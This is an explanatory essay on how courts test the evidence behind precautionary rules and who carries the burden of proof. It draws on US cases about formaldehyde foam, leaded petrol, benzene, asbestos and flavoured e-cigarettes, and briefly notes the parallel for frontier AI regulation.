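# Evidence Standards for Precautionary Rules When the Regulated Industry Disputes the Risk

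## What precautionary rules are and how their evidence is tested

A precautionary rule is a binding rule that a government adopts to prevent a harm whose existence, cause or size is still scientifically uncertain. Companies that sell the product often respond with their own experts, who say the harm is unproven, and a court then has to decide whether the rule stands. In April 1982, for example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. The agency had concluded that formaldehyde gas from the foam irritated residents' eyes, noses and throats and could give them cancer. The manufacturers disputed both findings. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban because the agency's file did not contain enough evidence.

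Such rules are based on the precautionary principle, which Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, traces to German air-pollution policy of the 1970s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Percival, a professor of environmental law, points out that this wording leaves open how serious the threat must be and which measures a government should take, so a judge could not apply it to a particular foam. The legislature that empowers a regulator has to fill those gaps, and the foam litigation was about the words Congress chose.

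Risk, in the strict sense, means that people know the odds. For example, an insurer with decades of fire records can estimate how many houses in a thousand will burn next year. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, often because the harm is new or takes decades to appear. Statutes use "risk" for both, and the CPSC's cancer estimate shows how easily uncertainty can be mistaken for risk. Its staff calculated between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people who lived with the foam for nine years. The calculation assumed, among other things, that a dose of formaldehyde affects humans as it affects rats, and nobody knew how likely that assumption was to be true.

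The same questions now apply to AI rules. Governments have begun to place binding duties on developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) while experts still disagree about how likely and how large the harms are. A regulator who orders those developers to test their models or report incidents can expect them to object, as the foam makers did, that nobody has shown the danger.

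### The life of a rule

A regulator can act only where a legislature has given it the power. Congress gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission that power in the Consumer Product Safety Act, and in October 1976 a consumer office under the Denver district attorney used the Act to petition for a safety standard for home insulation. The Commission judged whether the petition deserved an investigation, and took until March 1979 to order its staff to gather more information.

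The next step is the threshold finding, the statement about risk that a law requires a regulator to make and support before it may act. The CPSC had to find that the product posed an "unreasonable risk of injury", and it had to produce the evidence itself. Its staff collected formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation, and from 103 homes without it, which averaged 0.03. They also investigated 350 homes whose occupants had complained of ill health. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences whether there was a safe level of formaldehyde for irritation, and the Academy's committee could not identify one. The commissioners then judged the evidence their own staff had assembled.

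The CPSC voted 3 to 2 to publish a draft ban on urea formaldehyde foam insulation and opened it to 60 days of public comment. In *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*, the majority explained that warning labels would protect consumers too little. No one has to submit evidence at the comment stage, but manufacturers have good reason to, because a court will later look mainly at the file the agency had. The foam industry relied on eleven studies of workers, none of which found a statistically significant excess of cancer. Yet the most damaging study in the file, in which rats that breathed formaldehyde developed nasal cancer, came from the chemical industry's own toxicology institute, and the industry had told the Commission about the early results.

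The agency must give reasons for its final rule. The CPSC (1982) announced that it had voted 4 to 1 for the ban, citing irritation, sensitisation and possible cancer. Until then the agency had carried the burden of proof, but one clause shifted it to companies seeking an exemption, which had to demonstrate to the Commission that they could consistently make a foam without unreasonable risk. Congress had 90 days to veto or change the rule (Congressional Research Service, 1983).

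The foam makers then challenged the rule in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a challenger generally needs a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a ruling would probably repair, and under the main federal statute on agency procedure the action must be final. The foam makers easily met these conditions. The Act required the Commission to have "substantial evidence" for its finding in the record as a whole, and three appeals judges decided whether it did, without running tests of their own. They accepted that the foam appreciably raised indoor formaldehyde levels, but they rejected the use of the home measurements to calculate a cancer risk for the average home, because many of the readings came from homes whose occupants had already complained. The weakest point in the Commission's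 defence was that it never explained why it had not measured a random sample.

### Four things that "burden of proof" can mean

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision maker to consider a point. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* describes the standard for meeting this burden as much lower than the standard for winning on the point.

The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Maryland parents disagreed with a school district over their disabled son's education plan. The hearing judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, called the evidence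 evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden on the parents because they were seeking relief, and noted that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision maker must be. In most civil cases it is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

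The standard of review applies at a later stage and determines how closely a court examines a decision that a regulator or legislature has already made. In *Concrete Pipe*, a 1993 pension case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof concerns how sure one must be that a fact is true, while a standard of review concerns how sure one must be that somebody else made a mistake in finding it. Congress had mixed the two in the pension law at issue, which on its face required employers to show "by a preponderance" that a finding was "unreasonable or clearly erroneous". The justices compared this to asking a prosecutor to prove a charge "probably true beyond a reasonable doubt". Public arguments about "proof" of a product's harm often confuse the two standards as well.

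An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Velarin is an additive in floor varnish, and the regulator may ban it on finding that it causes cancer at the doses people are exposed to at home. Of 100 rats given a high dose, 14 developed tumours, compared with 2 of 100 given none. Among 5,000 varnish workers, researchers counted 12 cancers where they expected 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppose a careful reader of this evidence puts the probability of harm at 40 per cent. "More likely than not" means above 50 per cent. Courts have no agreed figures for the other two standards in the table, so the 25 and 75 per cent are made up for this example.

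| Who must show what | How sure the decision maker must be | Result on the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Agency must produce evidence of harm | Enough to consider the point | Agency passes on the rat study alone |
| Agency must persuade that velarin is harmful | More likely than not (over 50%) | Agency fails, with 40% |
| Agency must persuade that velarin is harmful | Reasonable possibility (25%) | Agency passes, with 40% |
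| Maker must persuade that velarin is safe | More likely than not (over 50%) | Maker passes, with 60% |
| Maker must persuade that velarin is safe | Clear and convincing (75%) | Maker fails, with 60% |

If the standard stays at "more likely than not", moving the burden of persuasion from the agency to the maker changes nothing here, because the maker wins either way. The move would change the outcome only if the probability were exactly 50 per cent or the legislature also raised the standard. People who campaign to "reverse the burden of proof" often want the higher standard as well, and the two demands should be argued separately.

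The standard of review can also change the result. Suppose the agency's scientists read the file less cautiously, arrive at 55 per cent, and the agency bans velarin under "more likely than not". The judges' own reading is still 40 per cent. If the law lets them decide afresh, they will strike down the ban. If they may ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached 55 per cent on this file, they may uphold the ban even though they think it mistaken. How much American judges defer to agencies varies with the statute and the period. Fisher (1998), in *Risk, Expertise and Judicial Review*, argues that it has depended largely on what judges think an expert agency is for.

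### The kinds of evidence

Regulators and industries draw on much the same kinds of evidence, and most of them turned up in the foam case.

- In animal studies, researchers give animals high doses so that a rare effect will show up in a small group. The difficulty is the step down to human doses. In the CPSC's *Commission Proposes Safety Notice For Up Foam Insulation Contracts*, the agency reported cancers in rats that breathed 15 parts per million of formaldehyde, nearly 190 times the average it later calculated for homes with the foam.
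- Population studies (epidemiology) compare rates of disease between groups of people. They concern the right species at realistic doses, but they easily miss small effects. The eleven worker studies covered 10,000 people in all. A risk of 51 in a million would add about half a case in a group of that size, so unless the workers' exposure was far above the residents', the studies could neither confirm the Commission's figure nor rule it out.
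- Surveys collect answers or measurements from a sample, and everything depends on how the sample came about. The 1,164 home measurements failed on this ground. A survey of opinions or intentions has the further weakness that people may not do what they say.
- Expert judgement can come from a panel or from a single specialist. A panel of government scientists advised the Commission to presume that formaldehyde could cause cancer in humans. The industry relied on a letter from a former director of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Dr Higginson, who called exact estimates from the single rat experiment "silly". In this role he was a counter-expert, meaning an expert whom the regulated industry puts forward to dispute the regulator's account of the risk.
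- Case reports describe individual events. The CPSC had about 1,600 complaints about the foam when it proposed the ban. Reports like these are often the first sign that something is wrong, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the symptoms would have occurred anyway.
- Statistical models turn other evidence into a number. The Commission fed the rat results and the home measurements into a program called Global 79, which gave a range for the cancer risk and no most likely value. A model of this kind inherits every fault in the data that go into it, and its precise output can hide them.

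Qualitative evidence is evidence not expressed as a measured effect size, such as complaints, expert opinions, interviews and focus groups. Industries tend to attack it as soft. In the foam case, the quantitative evidence did worse than might be expected because the Commission had based a very exact calculation on a skewed sample, while the judges were willing to believe the general claim that the foam raised formaldehyde levels.

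### The two errors

A regulator acting under uncertainty can mistakenly restrict a harmless product, which statisticians call a false positive, or allow a harmful one, which they call a false negative. Makers and customers notice a false positive at once and can say what they lost, while the victims of a false negative may fall ill years later and never learn why.

With the same evidence, a regulator can leave fewer harmful chemicals on sale only by banning more harmless ones, and vice versa. Suppose a hundred chemicals have files like velarin's, and the estimate of 40 per cent is right. Banning them all removes 40 harmful chemicals and 60 harmless ones. A "more likely than not" standard would leave them all on sale, which makes 40 mistakes instead of 60. But that count treats the loss of a varnish ingredient as equal to a cancer, and the probability at which acting is worthwhile depends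 on how bad each mistake is. Only better evidence, such as a larger worker study, reduces both kinds of error at once.

Much of the dispute over precaution is about whether regulating too much or too little is the worse error. Percival says critics of the principle think costly rules demanded by a frightened public endanger society more than hazards that science does not yet fully understand. He responds with the history of lead and asbestos, and notes that American regulators have generally reacted to harm after it appeared. Scientific convention guards more against false alarms than against missed harms. Researchers usually call an effect "statistically significant" only when chance alone would rarely produce a result so large, but this does little to keep a small study from missing a real harm. A finding of "no significant increase" may therefore mean only that the researchers studied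 too few people. Dr Higginson acknowledged this limit in the worker studies, which he thought weighed heavily against any considerable risk but could not exclude a minimal one.

Litigants in the foam case accused the CPSC of both errors. The manufacturers said the ban punished a sound product, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued because the ban covered only homes and schools. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, though the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that the Solicitor General, who decides on such appeals, wrote that he did not dispute the merit of the ban. The foam could be installed again, but in October 1983 the CPSC (1983) said that it still considered the foam hazardous and told its staff to monitor production and sales.

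## How much risk a regulator must show before acting

The CPSC lost the foam case because the court rejected its finding of an "unreasonable risk of injury", the phrase in its statute. Other statutes use other phrases, and much of the American law on precaution consists of judges deciding how much evidence each phrase requires. The readings most favorable to regulators came in two pollution cases in the mid-1970s.

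### Fibres in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore in Minnesota and flushed the waste into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres similar to asbestos, and Duluth and several other communities drank the water. Doctors associated breathing asbestos with cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was dangerous. The government sued under a water-pollution law that covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

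The government's evidence that asbestos in drinking water was harmful was thin, as Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, summarised it in 1976. A court-sponsored study found no asbestos fibres in people who had drunk the water for years, and animal experiments left it unclear whether swallowed fibres could pass from the stomach into the body. The remaining evidence was that asbestos workers had more gastrointestinal cancer than other people, possibly because they had swallowed some of the fibres they inhaled. In 1975 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, called this an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" and ruled unanimously that it was enough, because the statute covered potential as well as actual harm.

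The Eighth Circuit based its remedy on the strength of the evidence. A trial judge had ordered the plant to close at once, but the appeals court gave the company "a reasonable time" to stop dumping in the lake. However, it required the company to comply promptly with Minnesota's regulations on the dust the plant released into the air, because the link between cancer and inhaled fibres was better established.

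### Leaded petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it let engines run at higher compression. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps, down to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, challenged the rule together with other manufacturers and refiners.

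Both sides agreed that large doses of lead cause anaemia, paralysis and death, and that people absorb some lead from the air, where most of it came from car exhausts. They disagreed about how much exhaust lead reached the blood and whether that amount mattered. Food is the largest source for most people, old paint poisons small children, and lead from different sources is indistinguishable in the blood. The EPA treated 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, about half the level at which obvious poisoning sets in. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses 3.5 to identify children with unusually high exposure, so the EPA's warning level does not look overcautious today.

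The EPA began by estimating how much lead a man absorbs in a day. In an older experiment, a man who absorbed about 60 micrograms a day had reached the warning level. An ordinary diet accounts for 20 to 30 micrograms. The air in parts of several large cities held 5 micrograms per cubic metre, so a man there who breathed 20 cubic metres a day and absorbed 30 per cent of the lead in it would absorb another 30 micrograms.

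Two experiments supported the calculation. In Albany, volunteer prisoners lived in a climate-controlled chamber for 23 hours a day. Over 18 weeks, the blood lead of those who breathed heavily leaded air rose from about 20 micrograms to 37, while that of a control group on the same diet hardly changed. In the other experiment, researchers fed a man traceable lead for 160 days and found that 28 per cent of the lead in his blood came from the air, close to the 29 per cent the EPA had calculated. Outside the laboratory, women who lived within four metres of a busy highway averaged 23.1 micrograms, against about 17.5 for women further back.

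The manufacturers relied most on the Seven Cities Study, which had found no significant link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers, for example, breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. A study sponsored by DuPont, an additive maker, compared taxi drivers and office workers in four cities and had a similar result. The EPA answered that neither study had measured what people ate, and that diets differ between cities. It therefore compared people within the same metropolitan area, and found that city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban ones. DuPont's study fitted this pattern, since taxi drivers in Los Angeles had about 25 per cent more lead in their blood than office workers there.

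The agency also suggested, only as a hypothesis, that toddlers were swallowing exhaust lead that had settled in street dust. About half of toddlers eat dirt and other things that are not food. An Ethyl scientist used a tracer to test eight children whom doctors suspected of carrying too much lead, and found no sign that they had eaten such dust. The EPA replied that he had not allowed for the tracer reaching the children through food or air.

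### Two rulings on the same file

In December 1974 Judges Wilkey and Tamm, two members of a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel, set aside the EPA's rule on lead in gasoline. Their ruling, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), required the EPA to show that lead from exhaust measurably increased the amount in people's bodies, and that this increase caused a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population. Wilkey wrote that past harm was the only convincing proof of potential harm, and he dismissed risk estimates based on anything but facts. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) described the ruling as a serious impediment to public health regulation because it demanded so much proof. The D.C. Circuit then voted 6 to 3 to rehear the case with all its judges.

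In March 1976 the full court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion and started from the ordinary meaning of the statute. He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it then misses, so a power to act on danger must include a power to act before anyone is hurt. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had allowed the EPA to list pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, which Wright took as evidence that Congress knew how to require actual harm when it wanted to. The House of Representatives had also passed a version that required "specific findings" drawn from scientific evidence, but the final text left that requirement out.

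Ethyl also argued that even if the harm need not have happened yet, it must at least be probable. Wright conceded that the dictionary supported Ethyl but rejected the argument. He reasoned that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public just as a large chance of a milder one can. In Reserve Mining, the Eighth Circuit had accepted a low probability of harm, but the harm was cancer. The EPA had made a firmer finding, that there was a "significant" risk of widespread lead poisoning, and had ordered a gradual reduction instead of a ban.

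Wright put limits on this. The same court had earlier let the nuclear regulator give very little attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable, and Wright added that even a trivial harm that was certain to occur might not justify a rule. An agency also could not act on "hunches or wild guesses," though it could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and relationships that scientists suspected but had not confirmed.

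Wright also argued that the companies were holding the EPA to a scientific standard of proof. Scientists, he wrote, want to be 95 per cent certain, while a civil court requires only 51 per cent. His use of statistics is imprecise, since a result that passes a significance test is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to be true. But his legal point that a regulator may act on a finding scientists would still consider unproven does not depend on those figures.

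Judge Wilkey dissented in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, joined by Judges Tamm and Robb. The statute told the EPA to consider all the medical and scientific evidence, and he read this as an order to decide on that evidence alone, without policy judgements. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) called this reading "overextended", because a duty to consider the evidence does not rule out considering other things. Wilkey's criticism of the evidence is harder to dismiss. He objected that traffic police and garage mechanics, whose blood lead levels the EPA had cited, are not typical of the public. He also accused the agency of rejecting its opponents' studies for failing to control for diet and then relying on studies with the same flaw.

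Wright answered that the EPA had consistently preferred comparisons within one city, where diets are more alike. The dissenters thought this irrational, since rich and poor people in the same city eat differently. Wright replied that the soil a vegetable grew in might matter more than its price, though he said he had no scientific authority for the idea. Neither judge had evidence before him on that point. The objection does not apply to the Albany experiment, however, because the prisoners and their control group ate the same food. The prisoners' blood lead rose because of the air, which is the kind of past event Wilkey asked for. But the EPA admitted that nobody had observed a population made ill by exhaust lead alone.

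The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 1977 Congress adopted the majority's approach by amending the health provisions of the Clean Air Act to let the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

### The Benzene case

The Supreme Court considered this question in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed far more than 10. A study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers with lower exposures, where the researchers expected 0.2, but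 they warned that other chemicals might have been responsible. To justify the new limit, OSHA relied mainly on its general policy that employers had to reduce exposure to a carcinogen as far as was feasible if nobody could identify a safe level.

The Court rejected the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing the leading opinion for four of the five, reasoned that the Act was meant to make workplaces safe, and that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since people accept some risk when they drive a car or breathe city air. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit and that a lower limit would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol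 vapour containing 2 per cent benzene as significant and act on it.

The two examples differ by a factor of a million, but their units do not match, because one figure is for a single drink and the other is for repeated exposure. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for seventy years takes about 200,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 5,000, which is within a factor of five of the one-in-a-thousand risk Stevens thought worth acting on. Regulators have nevertheless used one in a thousand over a working life as a reference point since then.

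Stevens required less certainty than the result might suggest. OSHA had to show that the risk was more likely than not significant, but it did not have to show that the harm itself was more likely than not. An agency that is 60 per cent sure a chemical kills at least one worker in a thousand meets this standard, even though any particular worker will almost certainly not be killed by it. OSHA also did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions, and risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions.

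Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, thought Stevens had invented the requirement and that it would leave workers unprotected where science could not yet measure a danger. For benzene, OSHA eventually produced a measurement. In 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time estimating that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, compared with about 10 under the new limit. The demand for a finding had delayed the rule, leaving workers under the old limit for nine more years.

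### A stricter line on foam and asbestos

The Fifth Circuit asked for more than this. In *Gulf South* it read "unreasonable risk" as requiring the severity and likelihood of injury to be weighed against the burden on manufacturers and consumers. Besides criticising the skewed sample of homes behind the cancer estimate, the judges thought 240 exposed rats too few, because twenty more or twenty fewer tumours would have changed the prediction drastically. That is a large group by the usual practice of toxicology, where a standard cancer test uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. Wright had accepted an experiment on two men because it agreed with everything else in a large file. The CPSC had rested its cancer finding on one precise calculation, so the finding failed when the Fifth Circuit rejected that calculation.

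In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos causes cancer but still threw out most of the EPA's ban on it. The agency had banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That law allowed it to act against an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" adequate means. The court found that the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fall short, and had not properly weighed the dangers of the substitutes, such as brakes that might stop a car less well. The EPA had addressed substitutes in the petrol case, where it calculated that the compounds likely to replace lead would barely slow the decline in another group of pollutants, some of them carcinogenic.

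Cost also counted against the asbestos ban. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos shingles would cost at least 23 million dollars and save about a third of one life. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill more people than several of the banned products. Over the next quarter of a century, the EPA did not use that section of the Act to complete a ban on any other chemical already on the market.

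Congress responded in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs, which the Fifth Circuit had treated as part of that finding. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency considers costs when choosing among possible restrictions, but it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one.

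In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Chlorine makers, who use it in their equipment, were given five to twelve years to convert. Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, an asbestos victims' organisation challenged it as too weak, and the cases went to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban. In June 2025 the agency told the judges it would reconsider the rule, but a month later it dropped its plan to rewrite the rule, and the dispute returned to the court.

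### The action threshold

Wright's principle that graver harm justifies acting on lower odds can be turned into arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful. Let C be the loss from restricting it if it turns out to be harmless, and H the loss from leaving it alone if it turns out to be harmful. A regulator who restricts the product risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and one who does nothing risks p × H. Restricting is the better bet when

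p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

Let H be the harm from leaving a harmful chemical on sale and C the loss from banning a harmless one. If H and C are equal, the threshold for a ban is a 50 per cent chance that the chemical is harmful, the "more likely than not" standard. If H is 9 times C, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if H is 99 times C, to 1 per cent. Velarin, an invented varnish additive with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, falls below the first threshold and well above the other two. Among a hundred chemicals with the same evidence, about 40 would be harmful. Banning them all would cause a loss of about 60 C, while leaving them all on sale would cause harm of about 40 H, which is 360 C if H is 9 times C.

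H has to be the net loss, after subtracting what the restriction would cost even if the danger is real. This explains the result on asbestos shingles. If a rule costs tens of millions of dollars to save a third of a life, a judge may conclude that H is below zero, and then even certain harm would not justify the rule. C depends on the measure as well as the product. If H is 9 times the cost of a ban, the threshold is 10 per cent, but a milder measure that prevents the same harm for a tenth of that cost lowers it to about 1 per cent. For this reason, gradual cuts in lead, or a reasonable time to stop dumping, are easier to justify than a sudden ban. Legislatures often accept still weaker evidence for an order that only requires tests.

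The formula is less useful when the parties disagree about H, as they usually do in disputed cases. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of harm is 5 per cent. A manufacturer who values H at 4 times C gets a threshold of 20 per cent and opposes the rule. A campaigner who values H at 999 times C gets a threshold of 0.1 per cent and supports the rule. More tests on rats would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give a death or an illness against the loss of a product.

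If one side claims that H has no limit, the threshold falls towards zero and almost any suspicion is enough. The manufacturer can likewise claim that the ban itself might cause a catastrophe, and the formula then recommends both banning and not banning. So courts also require a minimum of real evidence, however severe the alleged harm. Wright's rule against wild guesses and Stevens's requirement of a body of reputable scientific thought are two versions, and EU law likewise forbids measures based on a purely hypothetical risk. The evidence in Reserve Mining is close to the least an American court has accepted. The Eighth Circuit had no proof that anyone who drank the water would fall ill, but it did have evidence of cancers among people who had inhaled similar fibres, and a theory of how swallowing them could also cause cancer.

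## Who carries the burden of proof

In the lead, benzene and foam cases, the government had to justify its rule, and companies could keep selling until it did. A legislature can instead require producers to prove that a product is safe before selling it, or it can place the burden on one side at first and shift it to the other once someone meets a condition.

Which party carries the burden of persuasion matters even though evenly balanced evidence is rare. Many files on new products contain hardly any evidence, and the party with the burden loses those cases as well as the ties.

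| Arrangement | Evidence evenly balanced | Hardly any evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must justify the rule | Product stays on sale | Product stays on sale | Benzene at work |
| Producer must prove safety before sale | Product stays off the market | Product stays off the market | New medicines, e-cigarettes |
| Burden moves to the producer once there is evidence of a serious threat | Regulator may restrict the product | Producer may go ahead | Phone masts in New South Wales |

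### When the regulator must justify the rule

Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a government should have good reasons before it restricts a lawful business. Fast (1996) complained in *Treating Uncertainty as Risk* that the EPA was escaping the burden without any change in the law. His example was the "reference concentration", the EPA's estimate of how much of an air pollutant people can breathe for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The agency's scientists start from the lowest dose at which studies found an effect, or the highest at which they found none. They divide it by "uncertainty factors" for gaps in the evidence, such as the step from animals to humans or a missing study on reproduction. If animals showed harm at 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, three factors of ten would bring the level down to 1. A chemical that few people have studied therefore gets a lower level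 than an equally harmless one that is well studied.

Fast argued that in its manganese assessments the EPA claimed the right to regulate wherever people might breathe more than this level, even if it could not name a harm at that exposure, leaving the producer to disprove the risk. He urged companies to fight the practice in court and in Congress, but his best evidence came from the EPA. The agency had written that exceeding the level did not necessarily indicate a risk to health, and that it was appropriate to look about ten times higher for risks that might be significant. Such a figure is a sensible way to choose which chemicals to study but a weak basis for a finding of significant risk, because it estimates where harm is unlikely, not where it begins.

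### When the producer must prove its case

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 openly puts the burden of proof on the maker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product if there is "a lack of a showing" that selling it "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health". No tobacco product is safe, so in practice the maker must show a net benefit. The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to the product against the people, especially teenagers, who might take up nicotine because of it. The law professor Erika Lietzan notes in The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) that the Act closely follows the provisions for new medicines. She adds that, according to the leading casebook, no maker of a new medicine has ever persuaded a court to reverse a refusal.

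In 2016 the FDA decided that e-cigarettes were tobacco products, so nearly every e-cigarette already on sale needed the agency's permission. By the deadline in September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products. Two of the companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids in flavours such as "Iced Pineapple Express".

In 2019 the FDA told applicants that it did not generally expect long-term studies and would consider other evidence, including published research, if that evidence was rigorous and relevant to their own products. In July 2021, after the applications were in, FDA officials wrote in an internal memo that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomised trial, which assigns people to products by chance, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. Officials relaxed this standard in a second memo in August,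 but the agency withdrew that memo eight days later. In September it refused both companies' applications, saying they had no trial, cohort study or other robust evidence that their sweet flavours helped adult smokers more than a tobacco flavour would.

The companies' evidence was weak. A literature review they had funded with other small firms found "not enough evidence" to determine whether flavours help people stop smoking. Vapetasia also had a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit. The FDA objected that the survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's flavoured products. The survey also covered only current and former e-cigarette users, so it could not show how many would have quit without e-cigarettes.

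A panel of the Fifth Circuit first sided with the FDA. In January 2024 the full court reversed the panel and accused the agency of sending manufacturers "on a wild goose chase". The Supreme Court heard the case as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, using Triton's legal name, and ruled unanimously in April 2025, largely for the FDA. *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025) reprints much of Justice Alito's opinion.

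Triton and Vapetasia said the FDA had changed its position on the studies it wanted, the product they should compare theirs with, and the type of device it was worried about. They also said it had urged them to submit marketing plans, with measures to keep the products from minors, and then not looked at the plans. American law lets an agency change its position if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons, and takes account of people who relied on the old position. On the first three complaints, Alito found that there had been no change to explain:

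- **Studies.** The FDA had never promised that a literature review would be enough. It had warned applicants in 2019 that it considered such reviews "a less robust form of support".
- **Comparison.** The FDA had not told applicants in so many words to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavour. But it had recommended comparisons between products and had worried publicly about flavours that attract the young. The companies had also attempted this very comparison in their applications, so they could hardly say it took them by surprise.
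- **Devices.** In 2020 the FDA had announced that it would act first against flavoured products sold in cartridges. That was a statement about enforcement, and it gave makers of refillable products no promise of approval.

The companies' best evidence was the "fatal flaw" memo. They argued that the FDA had secretly applied it, and pointed out that the agency rejected every application for a flavoured product until well after it refused theirs. Alito acknowledged that the memo was much harsher than the FDA's public advice. But he accepted the agency's statement that the memo played no part in its decisions, because the companies had not made the "strong showing of bad faith" that courts require before they question such a statement. A company that sees only the refusal letter will rarely be able to make that showing.

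The outcome was different for the marketing plans, which the FDA had skipped "for the sake of efficiency" because no plan it had seen before had reduced the appeal of flavours to young people enough. The FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to decide whether this was a mistake. It argued only that the mistake could have been harmless, meaning it made no difference to the result. The Fifth Circuit had accepted that argument only where the law required the agency to reach the same decision again. The justices thought this too narrow and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit.

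### What an agency must say in advance

In the Supreme Court's view, an agency that reviews applications need not say much in advance about the standard it will apply. Justice Alito noted that the FDA did not have to issue its guidance at all, and that an agency may generally work out its standard case by case. Its main duty is to avoid misleading people. If it has told applicants that a certain study will be enough, it must honour that or explain the change, and it should read any document it asks for.

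The FDA won largely because its advice had been so vague, and a regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits might conclude that it should promise nothing. Justice Sotomayor viewed the vagueness more favorably, writing in a concurring opinion reported by SCOTUSblog that the FDA had reasonably left manufacturers some flexibility about the form of their evidence. Lietzan thinks the ruling is correct under existing law but is uneasy about the practice, because companies have to piece the rules together from individual decisions. The FDA did not adopt its own rule on what applications must contain until October 2021, more than a year after the deadline and weeks after the refusals.

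The justices also declined to decide whether the FDA should have set its requirements by a formal rule, with public comment. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) listed this among the questions likely to return to the courts. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which the agency had to rethink or adopt properly (Konnath, 2026, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). The decision affected more than 1.2 million products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

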